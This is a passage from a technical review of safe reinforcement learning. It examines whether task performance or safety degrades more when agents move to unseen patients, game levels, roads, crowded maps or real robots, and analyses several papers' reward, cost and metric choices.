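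Given that trade-off, a better way to separate competence from safety in this setting could be to measure task failure by time with glucose above 180 and harm by time below 70. Insulin treatment is meant to lower high glucose, and its main acute danger is low glucose. The paper reports rates of both for unseen patients, and low glucose was more common for all seven algorithms. It doesn't report these rates for the training patients, so we can't tell which rose more from training to unseen patients.

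Return and cost return would be the obvious alternative. The appendix plots both for the training patients but gives neither for the unseen patients. Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because the reward and the cost both use the same clinical risk formula. The cost at each step is 0.35 times the clinical risk of the patient's current state. The reward is mainly the predicted risk over the next two hours if the agent does nothing, minus the predicted risk if it takes its chosen action.

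A reward of this kind can be higher for a patient who is doing worse. Suppose one patient's predicted risk would be 10 without action and 4 with the agent's action, for a reward of 6. A less stable patient might have a predicted risk of 20 without action and 9 with it, for a reward of 11, despite ending up at more than twice the first patient's risk. If unseen patients were less stable, return and cost would both go up, and the agent would seem to have become more competent but less safe.

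The cost limit in training was also only weakly related to the example limits. It allowed a total cost of 100 in a one-day episode. By the paper's formula for clinical risk, a patient whose glucose stayed at 225 mg/dL all day would incur a cost of about 91, so a policy could satisfy the constraint with a Time in Range of zero. The seven successful algorithms did far better than that on the training patients, presumably because the reward is also higher when risk is low. They missed the example limits on the unseen patients, but we don't know whether they exceeded the cost limit.

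Test length probably doesn't explain the difference between the columns. Training episodes lasted one day and tests lasted seven, which gives errors more time to accumulate, but according to the appendix, the researchers evaluated the training patients over seven days as well.

The other possibility is that patient 1 in each group is simply easier to treat. Researchers could check this by training reference policies on the other patients, but the study has none. Its main remedy, a shield, provides indirect evidence. Kwon and colleagues' shield is similar to the one for the simulated ant and cheetah, but it forecasts glucose instead of cost and adapts its forecasts to each patient. For type 2 diabetes with a pump, it raised CPO's Time in Range on unseen patients from 81.5% to 95.1%. Those patients were therefore not too difficult to control, and much of the original policy's time out of range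 was avoidable. Averaged over the same seven algorithms, however, the gains across all diabetes types were smaller, from 1.3 to 9.2 percentage points.

The shield's benefit is ambiguous in the same way as the degradation it repairs. When used with CPO for type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield raised Time in Range by 17% and cut the Risk Index by 58% and time out of range by 73%.

### The algorithm that didn't get worse

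PCPO is the only algorithm in the table with no generalization gap. On unseen patients, its Time in Range rose by 2 points and its Risk Index fell by 0.4. Ranking the algorithms by degradation alone would put PCPO first.

It was also by far the worst controller. Its patients spent more than 60% of their time out of range, whether or not it had trained on them. Kwon and colleagues call this a training failure rather than a generalization problem. The policy never learned to treat patient 1, so it had no skill specific to that patient that it could lose when treating others.

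PCPO also distorts averages. The mean fall in Time in Range is 10.4 percentage points for the seven successful algorithms, but 8.8 if we include PCPO. Anyone studying degradation should therefore set a minimum standard for nominal performance before looking at the shifted results. The example limits would work, since PCPO misses them by so much that their exact values don't matter.

### Agents on new game levels

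Task success is easier to separate from safety in games. Kenton and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of levels and tested them on new ones. They used a gridworld, in which an agent moves between squares to reach a goal, and CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They found that agents that had performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously on new levels.

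Each episode ends in one of three ways: the agent solves the level, has a catastrophe or runs out of time. Success and safety are thus both rates, in the same unit, and we can compare them without choosing a divisor. But the three rates always add up to 100%, which means that

fall in solved levels = rise in catastrophes + rise in timeouts.

Catastrophes can therefore rise by more percentage points than success falls only if timeouts become rarer. If an agent solved every training level, the design determines both the absolute and the relative comparison before the test. The agent had no timeouts in training, so in percentage points its safety cannot degrade more than its success. But it also had no catastrophes in training, so in relative terms a single one on a new level is an infinite increase.

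The paper presents its rates in charts rather than numbers, so here is an invented example.

| | Solved | Catastrophe | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| New levels | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Change in percentage points | −18 | +11 | +7 |

Percentage points and ratios lead to different conclusions here, as they did for the delivery robot. A more informative figure is the share of lost successes that became catastrophes, which is 11 out of 18, or 61%. Calculating it requires no exchange rate, because every lost success became either a catastrophe or a timeout. The share would be close to zero for an agent that stops when it is confused and close to 100% for one that carries on.

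The same breakdown helps in judging methods for preventing catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues found that combining several networks and blocking actions that a classifier labeled dangerous significantly reduced catastrophes in the gridworld, but similar methods didn't significantly reduce them in CoinRun. When a blocked action prevents a catastrophe, the agent may then solve the level or get stuck until time runs out. The catastrophe rate alone doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

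### Unseen roads

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, applied a similar design to driving. Their simulator can assemble an unlimited number of roads from pieces such as curves, roundabouts and intersections. They trained agents on different numbers of roads and measured how often the agents reached their destination, crashed or drove off the road. An agent trained on a single road did much worse on unseen roads than on that one. Agents trained on more roads reached their destination more often on unseen roads, crashed and drove off the road much less often, and had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

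Since success and safety improved together, this experiment gives little reason to think that one transfers better than the other. Crashing or leaving the road also ends the episode, so either one is automatically a failure at the task, as in the games.

Li and colleagues prefer the success rate to the return because roads differ in length and traffic. Under their reward function, a car earns about one point for each unit of distance, plus a small bonus for speed. It gains 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for crashing or leaving the road. A car that completes a road of length 200 therefore earns about 210 points, while one that crashes after 300 on a longer road earns about 295. If the unseen roads were longer than the training roads, return could rise even as more cars crashed.

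In a second set of tasks, collisions add 1 to the cost but don't end the episode. The car can hit a traffic cone and still reach its destination, so these tasks are better for comparing success with safety, because one can get worse without the other. Li and colleagues tested the agents from these tasks on unseen maps as well.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used the same simulator to test a new training method on unseen roads. During training, a vision-language model scores camera images for signs of danger, and a high score strengthens the penalty on cost before any collision happens. The table compares this method with PPO-Lagrangian. An episode counts as a violation if its cost exceeds the limit of 25, and as a catastrophe if it exceeds 100.

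| Unseen environments | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian | Violations, new method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy roads | 43% | 38% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium roads | 51% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Hard roads | 36% | 39% | 33% | 31% |
| Racing track | 18% | 18% | 2% | 8% |

Violations on the roads were usually severe, and 70% to 92% of PPO-Lagrangian's were catastrophes. On easy and hard roads, which method was safer depends on which of the two rates is used. These discrepancies may well be noise, since only the difference on medium roads was statistically clear.

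The racing track, from another simulator, shows how an error in one nominal value can change the conclusion. PPO-Lagrangian had few catastrophes in testing because it barely moved, with an average return of 0.10. The paper's text gives its training return as about 40, which would mean that it lost nearly all its racing ability but stayed largely safe. But the results table gives PPO-Lagrangian a training return of 0.7, and the abstract attributes the return of about 40 to the new method. If 0.7 is correct, the agent had never learned to race. Its return still fell by 86%, but the loss of 0.6 points is only about 1% of the 64 points that the best agents earned.

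Tetteh and Fleming also found that tests on "unseen" roads may not involve any shift. The simulator has 100 scenarios by default, and when a researcher requests a higher-numbered one, it starts again from the first without warning. Some of their "new" roads were therefore training roads. Catastrophe rates were about 40% for every method, which hid any difference between them. Increasing the number of scenarios to 10,000 solved the problem. If a study of degradation made the same error, some of its test roads would be training roads, and return and cost might both appear to transfer well.

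### More agents on the same map

The shift can also be to a more crowded environment. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trains groups of three agents among three obstacles, or six in three-dimensional tasks, and tests them with more agents and obstacles on a map of the same size. It reports both a safe rate and a success rate. As the number of agents grew, the existing methods failed to stay safe and often broke down. The paper's method stayed safe and in most cases had a higher success rate.

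Crowding creates more opportunities for harm as well as making the task harder. Suppose that any two agents have a 1% chance of colliding during an episode. Each agent has about a 2% chance of a collision in a group of three, and about a 10% chance in a group of 12, even if the agents avoid each other just as well. The number of goals each agent has to reach needn't change. A safe rate that falls faster than the success rate may therefore reflect greater exposure rather than poorer avoidance. Reporting collisions per encounter, alongside the rate per episode, would help distinguish the two.

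## Transfer from simulation to physical robots

All the shifts so far took place in a simulator, which records every reward and unsafe step exactly. Few studies of safe reinforcement learning measure both return and cost on a physical robot. The most useful is the SPiDR paper, in which As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized quadruped.

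### A penalty on uncertain moves

Domain randomization trains a policy on many simulators at once and requires only that the policy's average cost across them stay within the limit. The cost in some simulators can be much higher than this average, and the real robot may behave like one of those simulators.

SPiDR changes this only by adding a penalty for disagreement between simulators to the cost. After each action, several simulators predict the next state. Training then replaces the cost c with c + w·v, where v is the variance of the predictions, summed over the coordinates of the state, and w is a weight the engineer chooses. If the quadruped is walking steadily, the simulators nearly agree and the penalty is small. If it is about to stumble, they disagree, and the penalty makes the cost almost as high as if the robot had already done something unsafe. The policy therefore learns to avoid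 situations in which the simulated cost is least reliable. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within its limit.

To choose w, As and colleagues start with a large value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The robot does not learn during these trials, but the final SPiDR policy still depends on them. This method also leaves little margin, so a worn motor or a new floor could push the cost over the limit.

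### The race car and the quadruped

The car has to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. It earns reward for getting closer and for staying near the goal, minus small penalties for large or abrupt control inputs. Touching an obstacle adds the car's kinetic energy to the cost, and each step outside the arena adds 1. The quadruped follows commands to walk forwards, sideways or in a turn. Each step with any joint near the end of its range adds 1 to the cost, because the legs can then hit each other. As and colleagues ran five trials on the car and ten on the quadruped, with policies from five training runs.

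Domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on both physical robots, a car and a quadruped, while SPiDR met the limit on both. On the robots, domain randomization's cost was 6.2 times SPiDR's for the car and 26.1 times for the quadruped. When As and colleagues repeated the quadruped experiment with PPO instead of their usual learning algorithm, domain randomization again met the limit only in simulation.

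On the quadruped, SPiDR and domain randomization lost comparable amounts of return between simulation and reality. On the car, domain randomization got a lower return than SPiDR because it often overshot the target, while SPiDR's slower policies did not.

The paper plots returns as bars without giving their values, so we can only partly work out whether return or cost degraded more for domain randomization.

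| Scale | Quadruped | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Range scale | Cost rose by up to about 0.3; return degraded more if it fell further | No natural maximum for cost |
| Relative change | Cost, almost certainly | Cost, probably |
| Limit multiple | Real cost between 1 and 26 limits; no figure for return | Real cost between 1 and 6.2 limits; no figure for return |

The range-scale figure for the quadruped assumes trials of 1,000 steps and a highest cost of about 300, the last label on the plot's cost axis. If the highest possible return is about 30, the last label for return, a loss of more than 9 points would mean that return degraded more than cost.

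A positive return can fall by at most 100%. The quadruped's cost rose by more than that if its simulated cost was less than 13 times SPiDR's real cost. This is very likely, because its simulated cost was at most the limit and w is tuned to bring SPiDR's real cost close to the limit. For the car, the factor is only 3.1. The car may also have lost a lot of return, since the axis for real returns ends at 60 and the one that includes simulated returns goes up to 150.

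SPiDR allows a firmer comparison because its policy can partly stand in for a reference policy trained on the real robot. It walked about as well as the domain randomization policy while staying within the cost limit, so walking that well on the real quadruped didn't require as many unsafe steps as domain randomization took. Most of the harm from domain randomization's poor transfer was therefore to safety. We can conclude this without an exchange rate between reward and cost, as long as the two returns were about equal.

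On the car, domain randomization did worse than SPiDR on both return and cost, so the signs of the differences don't show which shortfall is larger. Excessive speed may explain both results, since a fast car overshoots its goal and hits obstacles harder. The collision cost is based on kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, so a car that makes the same contacts at 2.5 times the speed has about 6.2 times the collision cost. If the designers had based the cost on impact speed instead, the same driving would have produced a ratio of 2.5.

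### Does extra headroom solve the problem?

The policy trained with domain randomization may have exceeded the cost limit only because training had left its cost so close to that limit. To test a remedy, As and colleagues trained policies in simulation with lower limits of 7.5 and zero, then ran them on the real car. Both lower limits reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the original limit.

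This suggests that the car's violation was more than a small change in a policy with no margin. But the test with a limit of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because training found no policy that met that limit even in simulation. As and colleagues also argue that a lower limit makes a policy cautious everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR penalizes only the uncertain moves.

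Training on a wider range of physics didn't help either. In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues quadrupled the range of throttle settings, and the policy trained with domain randomization still exceeded the limit in the test environment.

### The denominators in SPiDR's simulated tests

In simulation, As and colleagues also tested policies on six tasks with physics that differed from training. The car policy, for example, was trained on a simplified model without tyre forces and tested on one that included them. SPiDR met the cost limit on all six tasks, while domain randomization and a policy trained only on the default physics failed on all six. RAMU, the method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, performed about as well as SPiDR on the walking and pole-balancing tasks, but only SPiDR met the limit on the car task.

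The paper plots cost divided by its limit and return divided by the best return attainable in the test environment, so only the return score is adjusted for a harder environment. This scaling makes it easy to choose a method for the test environment, but it can make cost seem to degrade more than return.

Suppose the best attainable return is 820 on the dry floor and 700 on the wet one. When the hypothetical policy's return fell from 800 to 680, its return score would fall from 0.98 to 0.97, and its cost score would rise from 0.8 to 2. The return score barely changes because the best attainable return also fell by 120 points, but the cost score still includes any unsafe steps that no policy could have avoided.

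The plotted scores also cover only the test environment. In an appendix, As and colleagues plot the difference between test and training cost, the degradation C1 − C0. This difference was larger for domain randomization than for SPiDR on every task. They provide no matching plot for return.

### Four numbers for each method

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) partly fills this gap, although its "deployment" environments are also simulated. It compares SPiDR and three other methods with a new one that estimates the physics of its surroundings as it acts, and it reports return and cost for both training and deployment. The cost limit is 10 for a navigation task from Safety Gym and 20 for a driving task. "Nominal" means training on the default physics, and "robust" means training against false observations.

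| Task | Method | Return | Change | Cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | New method | 35.2 to 49.6 | +41% | 9.5 to 8.9 | −6% |
| Navigation | Nominal | 93.0 to 91.4 | −2% | 9.7 to 29.6 | +205% |
| Navigation | Domain randomization | 61.2 to 83.2 | +36% | 9.6 to 35.9 | +273% |
| Navigation | SPiDR | 35.5 to 43.4 | +23% | 10.0 to 11.2 | +13% |
| Navigation | Robust | 30.2 to 12.9 | −57% | 9.8 to 24.1 | +147% |
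| Driving | New method | 434 to 365 | −16% | 14.0 to 16.8 | +20% |
| Driving | Nominal | 478 to 284 | −40% | 19.3 to 31.0 | +61% |
| Driving | Domain randomization | 455 to 405 | −11% | 15.4 to 21.6 | +40% |
| Driving | SPiDR | 441 to 280 | −37% | 15.6 to 18.5 | +19% |
| Driving | Robust | 435 to 366 | −16% | 21.0 to 27.8 | +32% |

In the navigation task, return and cost both rose for domain randomization and SPiDR, so cost degraded more than return on any increasing scale. Return may have risen partly because the test environments were easier than the wide mixture of simulators these methods train on. SPiDR's cost also ended slightly above the limit, although As and colleagues had found SPiDR safe on a version of the same task with a different learning algorithm.

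In the driving task, return and cost got worse for every method, so which of the two degraded more depends on the exchange rate between them. The two losses are equal at about 8 points of return per unit of cost for domain randomization, 10 for the robust method, 17 for nominal training, 25 for the new method and 54 for SPiDR. At a rate of 20, cost degraded more for the first three methods and return more for the other two. In relative terms, return degraded more only for SPiDR.

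All five methods underwent the same change of environment, so whether return or cost worsens more must depend partly on how the policy was trained. SPiDR lost return but stayed within the cost limit, while domain randomization kept most of its return but exceeded the limit. The exact rates are uncertain because SPiDR's deployment return of 280 has a reported spread of 200 points.

### Measurement problems on hardware

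Physical trials are slow and can break the robot, so samples are small. If a robot stays within its limit in all ten trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With five trials, it could be as high as 45%. Small samples are worse for estimating cost than return when cost comes mainly from rare, severe events, because a short test series would usually miss them.

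Return may also be harder to measure than cost. The quadruped's safety measure is joint position, which As and colleagues chose partly because the robot's sensors record it directly and reliably. The reward depends on how closely the robot follows a commanded speed, and a walking robot usually has to estimate its speed. Measurement error could therefore account for part of the return that both methods lost. The car's return is easier to measure, because a motion-capture system tracks the car's position and the goal doesn't move.

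On the real quadruped, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU failed because it had trained on a single simulator. Falls can distort a comparison of total reward and cost, because a fall usually ends the trial, and then neither can accumulate. Suppose a robot may take 25 unsafe steps in a trial of 1,000, but it takes 10 and falls at step 100. Its totals would show a large loss of reward and no cost violation, although it was unsafe four times as often as the limit allows. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the number of falls and the cost per step as well as the totals.

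Stopping a trial early for safety can make its return look better when rewards are negative. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm in simulation and continued its training on the real system. At each step, the arm's reward is minus its distance from a target. If a joint reaches its safety limit, the episode ends, and the cost is the current distance multiplied by the number of steps remaining.

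Suppose one arm stays half a metre from its target for all 100 steps, and another is equally far away when it triggers a stop after 20 steps.

| | Full episode | Stopped after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Return | −50 | −10 |
| Cost | 0 | 40 |
| Return minus cost | −50 | −50 |

The stopped arm has the higher return because it avoids 80 steps of negative reward, and its cost equals the total negative reward it avoids. Return and cost have the same unit here, so an exchange rate of 1 has a clear meaning. But this cost measures lost time on the task rather than damage to the arm, so someone worried about damage would need a different rate.

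### How few studies measure both

Josifovski and colleagues write that most safe reinforcement learning methods lack extensive real-world experiments. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) also describes constrained methods as tested mostly on simulated benchmarks and not shown to transfer. It runs its own policies on a real humanoid, but its constraints enforce smooth movement rather than safety. According to As and colleagues, earlier work on legged robots often used constraints to shape the robot's gait, judged the real robot mostly by eye and checked the constraints only in simulation. Few robot studies therefore report R0, R1, C0 and C1 together, and even the SPiDR paper gives the returns only as bars in a plot.

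More trials would help, but each one exposes the robot to a policy that may be unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes estimating a new policy's real cost before it ever controls the robot, using records from an older policy that already runs safely. If the new policy would choose a recorded action twice as often as the old one did, the costs from that step onwards count double. The new policy passes the test once an upper bound on its estimated cost falls below the limit. With a poor simulator, the test needs more data, but its guarantee still holds at full strength.

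So far, Tangri and Calliess have tried this only on simulated benchmarks, and their test doesn't require a minimum return. But the same weights would work on recorded rewards, so one set of records could provide estimates of both R1 and C1. The method works only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one prefers, so a new policy that behaves very differently would still need its own trials.
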